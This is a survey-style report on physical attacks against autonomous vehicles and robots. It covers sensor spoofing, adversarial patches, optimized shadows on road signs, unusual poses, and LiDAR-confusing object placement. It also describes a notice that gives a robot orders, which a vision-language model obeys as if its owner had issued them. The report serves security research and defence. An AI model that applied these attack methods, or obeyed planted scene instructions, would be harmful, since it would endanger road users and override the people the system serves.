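# Semantics-preserving physical attacks on autonomous perception and decision systems

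## How an autonomous system gets from sensors to actions, and how attackers have misled it

A semantics-preserving physical attack is a deliberate change to the physical scene that leaves the task the same for a competent human but makes an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone or robot arm, fail. Another motorist might make a lawful manoeuvre that causes a driverless car to crash, or someone might leave a box on the verge that makes it stop. In a kitchen, someone might move a cup so that a robot arm's usual reach knocks it over. In each case, the sensors measure the scene correctly. Most security research on these systems has dealt with other methods, mainly forged sensor signals and printed patterns that confuse neural networks. This section describes those methods and how the systems normally work, as background for the rest of the report.

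### One car behind another

Suppose a driverless car is coming up to a junction behind another car, which is slowing down and may be about to turn. In the classic design, the software handles this scene with a pipeline: a chain of modules that runs from sensing through perception, tracking, prediction and planning to control. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the same basic architecture in cars, ground robots and drones. (The title is security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge", a survey that puts a field in order. Two more surveys with that title appear below.)

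The sensors produce raw measurements, in which no objects, such as a car ahead, have been identified yet. Cameras deliver images. LiDAR, a laser scanner, emits infrared pulses and turns the returning light into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast things are approaching or receding. A satellite-navigation receiver and motion sensors measure the driverless car's own position and movement.

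Perception software identifies objects from the sensor measurements. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, write the output of a camera detector as a list whose entries each contain a box around an object in the image, a class label and a confidence score. The entry for the car ahead might be a box, the label "car" and a score of 0.97. A LiDAR detector gives a three-dimensional box, which includes the object's distance. Other perception software finds the lane markings and reads the traffic light. In parallel, a localization module works out where the driverless car is on its map, often to within centimetres.

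Each detection covers only one frame. The tracker links the box around the car ahead to the box around the same car in the previous frame, so the system can follow changes in that car's speed and position. If the detector misses the car in one frame, the tracker normally keeps its record of the car until the next.

The prediction module uses these tracks to forecast where nearby road users will move in the next few seconds. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the module's job as estimating the future position, heading, speed and acceleration of the objects around the vehicle. In the example, it might rate a right turn as likely and a full stop at the line as possible. A laser can measure the gap to the car ahead, but no sensor can measure what its driver is going to do, so the module has to infer that from the car's past movement and the road layout.

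The planner then uses the forecasts, the route, the map and the traffic rules to choose the driverless car's own path and speed. Its output is a trajectory, typically a list of points that the car should reach at set times. In this example, the trajectory would have the car slow down, keep its distance and stop if the other car stops. The control system converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole process repeats as the car moves and the scene changes.

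Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. In a strictly modular design, the planner receives a description such as "car, 20 metres ahead, braking, probably turning right" instead of the image. If the predicted turn is wrong, the planner has no independent way to detect the error.

Robots and drones usually have a shorter chain. According to Zhang and colleagues, they localize themselves, plan a path to a known goal and adjust it around obstacles, while road vehicles add tracking and motion prediction because they have to follow and anticipate other traffic.

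### Why cars carry three kinds of sensor

Each type of sensor has weaknesses that another can cover. A camera captures colour and text, so it can show that the brake lights are on, but it performs poorly in low light. LiDAR measures the shape and distance of the car ahead precisely but cannot tell a red light from a green one. Radar keeps working in rain and fog and measures speed directly, but its picture is coarse. Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, listed 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view when it unveiled its sixth-generation system. When that system began driving without human supervision, Waymo (2026) said that LiDAR and radar take over where something limits a camera's view.

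Khan and colleagues describe two main forms of fusion, the process by which software combines data from the sensors. Early fusion merges the data before detection, for example by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the resulting bounding boxes. If the LiDAR's box, projected into the image, overlaps the camera's box by more than a set threshold, the system treats the two as one object.

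Fusion matters for security because data from other sensors can contradict false data from the one under attack. An attacker who erases the car ahead from the LiDAR data may achieve nothing if the camera still detects it. But Khan and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the matching rule, and researchers have built objects that mislead camera and LiDAR at once.

Manufacturers disagree about whether the extra sensors are necessary. Tesla uses only cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for driverless operation at scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and that the company's record does not settle the debate.

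### Models that merge the stages

In the modular chain, engineers must design every interface by hand, and an early error can grow as it passes through later stages. End-to-end driving models replace the chain with one neural network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or steering commands. Developers train the network by having it imitate recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation. The network still has to handle the car ahead and its possible turn, but it may not produce a separate forecast that an engineer can inspect.

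Vision-language-action models add language. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, give the general form as

a = H(F(x))

where x is everything the model receives: camera images, perhaps LiDAR points, the vehicle's own speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is a vision-language model, a large network that handles images and text together, and H is the part that converts its internal representation into an action a. Robot arms use the same scheme. *VLAMotor* (2026), a paper on testing such robots, gives the instruction "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk" as an example. Some of these models are a single network from end to end. Others have two parts, a slow one that reasons about the scene and breaks the task into steps, and a fast one that produces the movements.

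The field has changed quickly since 2022, when Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied predominantly on modular systems and built end-to-end ones only for demonstrations. In August 2026, Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end driving. Nvidia now offers carmakers a vision-language-action model with 32 billion parameters, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

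Waymo's design sits in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own path. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the vision-language part much like the systems that Tesla and Wayve describe.

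The names of the stages remain useful for a merged model, which still has to perceive, anticipate and choose. Evidence about the modular chain carries over less easily. The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covers more attacks than any other cited here, excludes end-to-end and foundation-model designs, so its conclusions hold for the modular chain.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model's output changes. Let f be the model, x the original input (an image, say) and v the alteration. In the usual formula, x + v is an adversarial example if

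f(x + v) ≠ f(x), subject to ‖v‖ < ε

where ‖v‖ is the size of the alteration, for instance the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is a small limit. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, state it more generally, for any way of altering the input and any measure of distortion, and add that the result must still be a legitimate signal of its kind.

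The definition limits the size of the change to at most ε as a proxy for keeping the correct answer the same. Without this limit, anyone could change the output by replacing a photograph of a stop sign with one of a tree, and the model would be right to answer differently.

The formula describes numbers inside a computer. Someone who can edit a car's camera images directly already has access to its computer and has little need for a subtle attack, so the attacks that matter to road users start outside the vehicle. Most attention has gone to two families of these attacks.

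Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal. Against LiDAR, the attacker fires laser pulses that imitate reflections, so that the point cloud shows a vehicle that does not exist or omits a real one. Against satellite navigation, the attacker transmits forged satellite signals, and the receiver computes a wrong position. Against radar, the attacker imitates the radar's own waveform. In 2020, Modas and colleagues cited an attack that succeeded 75% of the time in making a LiDAR detector report a phantom vehicle just in front of the car. But Zhang and colleagues judge that faking an object at such close range remains difficult against modern LiDARs, some of which randomize the timing of their pulses so that an attacker cannot easily match it. They also find that satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and that current systems check their position against other sensors.

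An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a neural network err. The attacker runs a detector on a picture containing the pattern, adjusts the pattern to bring the output closer to the desired mistake, and repeats this over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions so that the patch still works when printed and viewed by a moving camera. Such a sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier report a speed-limit sign. Other patches hide objects from the detector or disrupt lane detection. Patches can be conspicuous. The attacker usually limits the pattern's area but not its colours, and a human driver who notices a garish sticker on a stop sign still stops. The main weakness of a patch is that its pattern is fixed while the victim's view of it changes. A patch aimed at the camera may also leave the LiDAR unaffected.

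It is hard to judge from the literature how much either family threatens a car with several sensors. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or localization, and researchers had evaluated only 4 of them against a system with sensor fusion.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attack achieves

Computing a patch takes some knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the internals of the victim's model, such as its structure and parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the input will affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and can at most observe the model's outputs. The attacker then usually probes the model repeatedly, or develops the attack on a different model and hopes it also works on the victim's. Intermediate cases are called grey-box. Zhang and colleagues report that black-box versions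 are usually weaker, and that some published attacks assume an implausibly well-informed attacker. In one of these, the attacker plans forged satellite signals using the victim's own LiDAR data, which a stranger at the roadside is unlikely to have.

An attack's success can be judged by its component-level or system-level effect. A component-level effect is an error in one module, such as when a patch on the car ahead stops a driverless car's detector from reporting that car. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole machine physically does, such as braking for no reason, leaving its lane or driving into the car ahead. A component-level effect does not guarantee a system-level one. Shen and colleagues mention a missed object that is still too far away for braking to matter, and a missed detection that the tracker compensates for. The physical setting can also make an error worse.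 Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that a perception model that is harmless on its own can be hazardous once it drives motors.

Spoofing and patches both leave evidence that defenders can look for. A forged laser return does not come from a real object, so timing checks or a comparison with the camera may expose it. A patch is a pattern that does not belong on the sign. For years, research focused mainly on such attacks. Of the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022, more than 86% concerned perception, and none studied prediction or planning.

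By 2025, the survey by Zhang and colleagues had a category for attackers who leave the sensors alone and manipulate physical objects or the movement of other road users. Some of these attacks still depend on specially computed shapes, but others need only a real car on a carefully chosen course or everyday objects in carefully chosen places. If the car ahead really drifts towards the edge of its lane, camera, LiDAR and radar all correctly detect the drift, so fusion has no conflict to resolve and a check for forged signals has nothing to find.

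## What makes an attack semantics-preserving

The usual formula for adversarial examples limits the size of the change to the input, but in physical scenes that size is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. When the car ahead drifts half a metre within its lane, thousands of camera pixels and laser points change, yet a driver behind it sees the same road and has the same task. Sliding a cup a few centimetres towards the edge of a table barely changes the image, but a careful person might now reach differently. A definition for physical attacks therefore has to specify directly what must stay the same.

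### From software files to physical scenes

Researchers who study malicious software met this problem first. A malware classifier such as DREBIN, which inspects Android apps, converts each app into a list of numbers that record, for example, which permissions the app requests. An attacker can calculate which numbers to change so that the classifier calls the app harmless. But the attacker then needs an actual app with those numbers, and it still has to run and do its damage. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the world of real objects the problem space and set out four constraints that an attack there must satisfy. If z is the original file, T the change and z′ = T(z) the result, then:

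- T must belong to 𝒯, the set of changes available to the attacker.
- z and z′ must agree on every test in Υ, a set of tests of meaning.
- z′ must pass every test in Π, a set of tests of plausibility.
- A(z′) = z′ must hold for every operation A in Λ, the routine preprocessing that the attack has to survive.

Their own attack grafts working pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one. Each piece sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. With full knowledge of the classifier, they evaded DREBIN and a hardened version of it with every malicious app that their grafting software processed without an error.

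In a street or a kitchen, the available changes are whatever an outsider can do to the scene, such as parking a van, changing lanes, putting down a box or sliding a plate. Physics limits these changes, and an attacker may accept legal limits too. In a low-liability manoeuvre, the attacker harms the victim while avoiding collisions and obeying a stated set of traffic rules. These limits deliberately narrow 𝒯. Real changes also have side effects. Grafted code needs supporting code, which alters more of the numbers the model receives, and a van that narrows the lane also hides part of the pavement. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the numbers exists, but an attack on the numbers does not guarantee a real one. A planner's failure on an edited LiDAR recording therefore shows little about the road until somebody can stage the scene.

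For software, preserving semantics means that the altered file still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so Pierazzi and colleagues instead use a set of tests, such as running both versions on the same input and comparing the outputs. For a scene, the corresponding tests check task identity, meaning whether the goal, the instruction and the kinds of objects present are the same as before. For example, a delivery robot still has to reach number 12, its instruction is unchanged, and the pavement still has pedestrians and bins on it. The tests can't require every bin to stay in exactly the same position, because that would rule out most of the attacks this definition is meant to capture. But they have to check more than the goal, or a street full of rubble would count as the same task.

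Malware writers need their changes to preserve semantics because malware that stops working is useless to them. Someone who wants a driverless car to crash has no comparable need, but the constraint still matters because it makes the failure informative. If the attack changed the task or made it harder, a failure would be little evidence of how the system handles the original task.

An attack is plausible if a person who inspects the result would take it for an ordinary thing of its kind. Pierazzi and colleagues consider plausibility more subjective than preserved semantics, and researchers often need people to judge it. They apply both constraints to an earlier physical attack that fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Other people could still recognize the wearer, so the meaning was preserved, and smooth colour transitions made the frames look like a product someone might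 buy.

An attack can preserve meaning and still look odd. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and must get it past an automatic copyright filter. The match has to stay watchable, but viewers do not mind strange cropping or a thick border. How ordinary an attack must look depends on who is watching, and a driverless car may have nobody on board to become suspicious. It makes sense to report plausibility for every physical attack but not to require it.

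Robustness to preprocessing carries over least directly from software to vehicles. Routine clean-up can undo an attack on software, for instance by deleting code that never runs. In a vehicle, the counterpart is the processing of a measurement before the planner uses it, including noise filtering, fusion and tracking. A real object usually survives this processing because engineers design the filters to keep real objects. But a tracker that smooths movement over several frames may flatten a brief swerve, and the eyeglass-frame attack depended on the lighting and the distance to the camera.

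### The test

With these adjustments, an attack is semantics-preserving if it meets four conditions:

1. The change is real, and the sensors report it truthfully.
2. The task is the same for a competent human.
3. Safe success remains possible.
4. The system fails, although it succeeds without the change.

Pierazzi and colleagues have no equivalent of the third condition, because a file has no task to complete. The condition is essential in traffic because if a driver swerves into a gap so short that nobody behind could brake in time, the resulting crash is not evidence of a weakness specific to the software. The fourth condition requires a comparison with the unaltered scene, since the attack did not cause the failure if the robot drops the cup anyway. Failure includes collisions and semantic denial of service, in which a planner stops or abandons its trip when it could safely continue.

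### Two grades

The task can stay the same while the right way to do it changes. Let C(s) be the set of correct actions in scene s, as a competent human would judge them, and let a(s) be the action that the system takes. In the original scene s the system acts correctly, so a(s) belongs to C(s). In the altered scene s′ at least one correct action exists, but a(s′) is not among them. That leaves two possibilities:

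- First grade: a(s) ∈ C(s′). The old action would still be correct, and the system abandons it.
- Second grade: a(s) ∉ C(s′). The old action has become wrong, a human would notice, and the system does not adapt.

A driverless car that stops for a harmless box on the verge fails under the first grade, because it should have driven on as it would have without the box. A robot arm that makes its usual reach and knocks over a cup that someone has moved fails under the second. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) bases its robot tests on the second grade, rearranging the objects in a scene while keeping the instruction the same and the task achievable. A system that notices a change but responds badly, for example by swerving when it should slow down, also fails under the second grade, because carrying on as before would not have been safe either.

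In a close precedent from image classification, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In a sensitivity-based example, the model's output changes although the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the model's output does not. The paper illustrates the second kind with a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while the model still classifies it as a 3.

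They also found that protection against one kind can increase exposure to the other. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. The researchers then altered digits by hand, within that limit, until people read them as different digits. The model agreed with the human readers on only 12% of these images, about the rate expected by chance, because it had become insensitive even to changes that turned one digit into another. A robot trained to disregard irrelevant changes in a room might fail in the same way, though an experiment on handwritten digits cannot establish that.

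### Six cases

The table below applies the test to six cases. The last is a performance, published in 2020 by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, in which a slow-moving handcart full of phones made Google Maps show a traffic jam on nearly empty streets.

| Case | Real and truthfully sensed? | Same task for a competent human? | Safe success possible? | How the system fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
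| Lawful cut-in | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the gap leaves time to react | Keeps its speed or reacts wrongly | Passes, second grade |
| Shadow on a stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads another sign or none | Passes, first grade |
| Printed patch on a stop sign | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Reads another sign or none | Borderline |
| Forged laser return | No | Yes | Yes | Brakes for an object that is not there | Does not pass |
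| Sign that gives a robot orders | Yes | Yes, if a human would ignore the sign | Yes | Obeys the sign | Borderline |
| Weckert's phones | Yes | Yes, for someone who can see the street | Yes | Shows a jam on a clear street | Passes, first grade |

The forged laser return is the simplest to exclude, because it makes the LiDAR detect something that is not in the street. Spoofing that hides real objects is also excluded, because the LiDAR data again do not match the street. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026) cites a demonstration in which long-range LiDAR spoofing removed real objects from a vehicle's perception under realistic high-speed conditions.

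Identifying where the attacker first gets in helps to classify the two borderline cases. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks on robots and vehicles that rely on large general-purpose models, classifies each attack by the first thing the system trusts that the attacker corrupts. Suppose someone puts up a notice telling robots to turn back. The camera works and the software reads the text correctly, but the model treats the text as a command with the authority of the robot's owner. The survey uses a different category for attacks that corrupt the observation itself by disturbing the image, the light or another raw signal. The two categories also need different defences. Better vision does not stop the attack with the notice, because the robot needs a way to check who may give it instructions. Filtering for malicious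 text does not solve the problem either, since "turn back" is a harmless phrase.

Whether the notice preserves the task depends on how people would treat it. A human courier would ignore a sheet of paper addressed to robots, so it meets all four conditions. A convincing fake "road closed" sign would turn the courier back too, so it fails the second condition. The sheet of paper is still unusual among these attacks because it adds a competing instruction, while the others change only what surrounds the original instruction.

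Printed patches are harder to classify. A camera accurately records the real paper and ink, so on a literal reading a patch is semantics-preserving. Liu, Guo and colleagues nevertheless group patches with forged sensor signals as corrupted observations. The best reason to separate patches from semantics-preserving attacks is that the pattern's only role in the scene is to act on a neural network. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), researchers placed the same computed pattern beneath different objects and disrupted a robot's handling of whichever object they chose. They tested it on five robot control models. A person's description of the objects on the table and their positions would not explain the failure.

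Shadows, by contrast, fall on road signs every day, but this is a difference of degree. A shadow that an attacker shapes carefully enough is more or less a patch made of light. Liu, Guo and colleagues might well classify it as a corrupted observation, since their category includes disturbed light.

### Weckert's phones

According to NDTV, Google Maps inferred congestion from the number of phones on a street and how fast they moved. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that Weckert collected 99 real phones, each with its own account and SIM card. Daily Herald's *A man walked down a street with 99 phones in a wagon* says that an assistant pulled them through Berlin, where streets on the map went from green to orange to red. Every phone accurately reported that it was moving at walking pace. This is a failure of the first grade because the streets should have stayed green.

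Some early coverage said the video might be fake, but Weckert confirmed to Android Authority that it was real. Other people reproduced the effect, once with as few as 20 phones. But the effect was fragile. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* says that the cart had to keep moving up and down the same street and that the jam disappeared when another vehicle using Maps drove past. The attack also targeted a map rather than a vehicle. Weckert told Vice that the false jam would send drivers along other routes and could cause a real jam there, so the physical harm would be indirect.

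Before Weckert, a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, tried to stop commuters from cutting through his neighbourhood by sending the navigation app Waze daily reports of wrecks and speed traps. His method fails the first condition because the reports were false. Within two weeks they had stopped appearing on the map, and Waze eventually expelled him. Weckert's case, by contrast, involved no false reports for Google to find, so it would have had to work out that the phones were not in cars. A spokeswoman said at the time that Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

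### Other meanings of "semantic"

The word "semantic" has several unrelated uses in this literature. Shen and colleagues define "semantic AI security" by two gaps that an attacker has to bridge. The first is between what someone can do in the street and a model's input, and the second is between a model's error and the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Firing a laser at a sensor can bridge both gaps, so it counts as semantic in their sense, although it fails the first condition for a semantics-preserving attack.

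*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses the term "semantic attacks" for computed patterns that make a map-building model omit parts of the road or add parts that do not exist. In a small proof of concept, the researchers chalked such patterns on a real road, and the model detected a nonexistent pedestrian crossing. Physically, these attacks closely resemble printed patches.

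Other papers use "semantic" to refer to language and software. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "semantic and digital attacks", which manipulate software interfaces, with physical interventions. Under that division, moving a cup would be a physical intervention, not a semantic attack. Gong and colleagues list "semantic manipulation" as one of four categories, alongside visual manipulation, signal manipulation and the compromise of middleware, the software that connects a robot's components.

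The phrase "semantics-preserving" appears in work on programs and images. Pierazzi and colleagues use it for rewriting code without changing what the code does, and Tramèr and colleagues use it for slightly rotating or shifting a digit. Physical attacks of this kind have no settled name. *EnvTrap* calls its attacks "environment-only". Liu, Guo and colleagues have a category for the "physical semantic environment", but its examples are signs, screens, labels and other things that carry a message. They have another category for attacks on a robot's record of where objects are, but they describe that record as forged or corrupted. If someone really moves a cup and the robot locates it correctly, the attack fits neither category well.

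### Who decides that the task is the same

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a formula for similarity of meaning, which would remove the need to ask people, is as hard as classifying the images in the first place. If a distance measure always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The measure would then give a perfect classifier, and nobody would need the flawed one under attack. Their proof concerns image labels, but there is no reason to expect scenes and tasks to be easier.

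The remaining option is to ask people whether the meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues showed each altered digit to several people and counted its meaning as changed only if more than 70% agreed on a new label. The check was necessary because, at the largest size of change they allowed, their automatic method altered what people saw in only 37% of attempts, while alterations made by hand succeeded in 88%. For robots, Liu, Lei and colleagues had five volunteers judge whether each rearranged layout looked like a plausible place to work. Judging a layout plausible does not show that the task is unchanged or that a person would act safely in it.

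Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage, disguises and smoke deceive human observers, and that people under time pressure can fall for some of the same alterations that fool neural networks. Comparing a human with a machine is fair only if both have roughly the same time and information. A panel that studies a photograph of a cut-in at leisure does not show what a driver could do in one second.

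Weckert's phones are a difficult case. Anyone standing in the street could see that the street was clear, but a person who had only the phones' positions and speeds would probably have reported a jam, as the map did. By the standard of the person in the street, the software failed at something easy, but its output was reasonable given the poor data it had. The problem is smaller for a driverless car, whose cameras capture much of what a driver would see, but it remains whenever a person would rely on something the car cannot sense.

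### Attack or accident

Weckert got his idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where he noticed that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although there were no cars nearby. The demonstrators' phones had accidentally caused the same error that he later caused on purpose. The two events may be indistinguishable from the data alone.

An attack differs from an ordinary failure because someone causes it deliberately. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition under which an adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to cause a mistake, and they stress that the input need not be special in any way. Liu, Guo and colleagues draw the same line in robotics. A robot missing an obstacle is a safety failure, and it is also a security failure if somebody caused the miss deliberately, even when the collision is identical. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the world,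 likewise recommends separating security threats from ordinary uncertainty and physical failure before analysing them.

The distinction between an accident and an attack matters in practice even when the physical harm is the same. If an arrangement of parked cars and pedestrians that confuses a planner occurs by chance once in ten million kilometres, an operator might tolerate the risk. But an attacker who knows the arrangement can stage it every evening at the same junction, and can look for another after the operator fixes the first. Average performance in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to performance against an attacker.

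Intent is also hard to establish afterwards. A vehicle's log can record the distance and speed at which another car cut in, but not whether its driver was malicious or careless. Recorded incidents can reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. To show that someone used it deliberately, investigators need evidence from outside the vehicle, such as messages, repeated visits by the same car or, as with Weckert, a public explanation by the person responsible.

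## Natural scenes and ordinary objects that mislead perception

Most photographs of road signs show them upright and evenly lit, and a network trained on such photographs can come to depend on those conditions. If the light or the angle changes, the network may mislabel or miss a sign that drivers can still read. These errors happen by accident in everyday traffic, but an attacker looks for a condition that the model handles badly and creates it deliberately, sometimes using only a piece of cardboard.

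### Shadows on signs

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, let the attacker change only the shape and position of a triangular shadow on a road sign. They simulated the shadow in a photograph by multiplying the lightness of every pixel inside the triangle by a factor k, without changing the colour. In a set of real shadow photographs, k averaged 0.43.

The search looks for the triangle V that makes the classifier least confident of the right answer:

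minimize f_true(S(x, V, k)) over V

Here x is the photograph, S is the shading operation and f_true is the classifier's confidence in the sign's true label. The black-box attack needs only the classifier's scores for the shaded pictures. Its search method, particle swarm optimization, repeatedly shifts each triangle in a population of candidates towards the best one found so far, and stops when the predicted label changes.

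On photographs, the shadow attack fooled a classifier of US signs (LISA-CNN) 98.23% of the time and a classifier of German signs (GTSRB-CNN) 90.47% of the time. A successful attack took about 91 queries to the first model and 127 to the second. With fainter shadows (k = 0.70), the rates fell to 73% and 67%, which suggests that an overcast day would weaken the attack.

For the outdoor test, the researchers used cardboard to cast the shadow on a 25 mph sign and filmed it while moving towards it. The classifier was wrong in all 220 frames and read 35 mph in 96% of them. In an indoor test, which used a flashlight in a dark stairwell, the classifier misread four speed-limit signs in 95% to 100% of frames. The outdoor result comes from one sign and one video, and the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame. A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, so the test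 skipped a step at which the attack might have failed or done more damage.

A fixed piece of cardboard casts a moving shadow as the sun crosses the sky. In simulation, Zhong and colleagues found that such a shadow could be harmless for most of the day and fool the classifier for dozens of seconds to several minutes. An inspector who visited at another time would find the sign classified correctly.

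Part of the weakness came from the training data. Retraining both classifiers with a random shadow on every picture reduced the attack's success rate, but only to 59% on US signs and 74% on German ones. Accuracy on unaltered signs barely changed.

Newer models seem to cope better with shadows. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the shadow attack on four versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images to text and often supplies the vision part of larger multimodal models. Accuracy fell by between 3 and 16 percentage points, from 93–98% to 79–95%. The images were photographs of everyday scenes, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for road signs. The researchers also asked six larger models questions about the images, and the shadows had little effect on most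 of them. The largest drop was 13 points, and LLaVA-1.6 showed no drop. But the researchers had computed those shadows against the vision part alone, and shadows computed against the complete model might be more effective.

Their own attack instead projects a coloured triangle of light, using a flashlight, a sheet of coloured plastic and a paper stencil. In digital tests it cut the accuracy of the four CLIP models to between 11% and 36%. A bright coloured triangle on a household object is closer to a printed patch than to a shadow, because nothing in the scene would ordinarily produce it. The physical tests ranked the models differently. OpenAI's CLIP was the most affected by edited images but among the more resistant to real projected light, while EVA-CLIP ranked as more resistant in the digital tests than in the physical ones. Anyone relying on the digital tests alone would have misidentified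 the vulnerable model. All the models tested date from early 2024 or before, so the results may not hold for the multimodal models now entering cars.

### Unusual poses

A school bus on its side is still a school bus. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested whether image classifiers agree, using detailed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects. The attacker may change only the object's pose, which six numbers w describe, three for its position and three for its rotation. The search tries to find

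w* = argmax f_t(R(w))

where R(w) is the image of the object in that pose and f_t is the classifier's confidence in some wrong label t. The researchers could follow the slope of this function towards a wrong label, but they hardly needed to, because random poses worked so well.

The main target was Inception-v3, a Google image classifier. It recognized 83% of the objects in ordinary views, but it recognized the typical object in only about 3% of random poses. Rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees was sometimes enough to change a correct answer. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs. Adding misclassified poses to the training data didn't help much with new objects of the same kind.

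The 3% figure overstates the danger on the road, because most of the random poses will never occur in traffic. They included buses floating upside down and objects far from the camera. Alcorn and colleagues recreated some misclassified poses from photographs on the internet, so the failures are not just a product of the rendering software. They did not stage any of the attacks physically. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the work on the boundary between adversarial attacks and a model's general difficulty with unfamiliar inputs.

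People are much better than vision networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, if they have time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%. With unlimited viewing time, people named 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly, compared with 70.1% for the best of five vision-only networks. The comparison was biased because the researchers had picked almost half of the rotated images for having fooled another network. On the remaining rotated images, the best network still scored only 82%, while people were nearly perfect.

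When an image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell towards that of the networks. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average. A driver who only glimpses an overturned van may do little better than the software, though two seconds would probably be enough to work out what it is.

One multimodal model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, nearly matched the people, scoring 97.7% on rotated objects, while the versions of GPT-4 and Claude available in 2024 lost much of their accuracy. Trouble with odd poses is therefore not inherent in neural networks. However, the test was easy, with single objects on blank backgrounds and the right answer always among the choices. The models tested are also now two years old.

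### Marines under a cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a US military test that revealed a similar weakness. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent several days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. They then asked eight Marines to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

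The Marines didn't need access to the model or a search algorithm. They guessed that it had learned what walking people look like, so they avoided looking that way. A human guard would have noticed the somersaults and become suspicious of a box that moved and giggled. The fir tree is a weaker example, because camouflage also works on people. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and his account doesn't include false-alarm rates or describe the model. The story is good evidence that people can find such failures by improvising, but it doesn't show how common the failures are.

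### Ordinary objects in a laser scan

Each point in a LiDAR scan records only where a laser pulse hit something. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every point as vehicle, ground, vegetation and so on. It has to use the surrounding points because a single point on a car door looks like a single point on a wall. An object placed near a parked car can therefore change the labels of points on the car, even though the laser measures both correctly.

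Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, exploited this with cardboard and road signs. The attacker may add a few small objects of any shape and chooses only where to put them. Before the attack, the attacker records the site with a similar LiDAR, adds small clusters of points to the recording and searches for the locations that minimize

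L = L_seg + αL_sem + βL_occ

L_seg falls as more of the car's points receive the label "ground". L_sem falls as the network's summary of the whole scene becomes more like its summary of a scene without a car. L_occ penalizes locations hidden from the LiDAR, and α and β set the relative weights. The software generates clusters with new random shapes in every round, so the solution can't depend on any particular object's shape. The search also favours locations where small placement errors make little difference.

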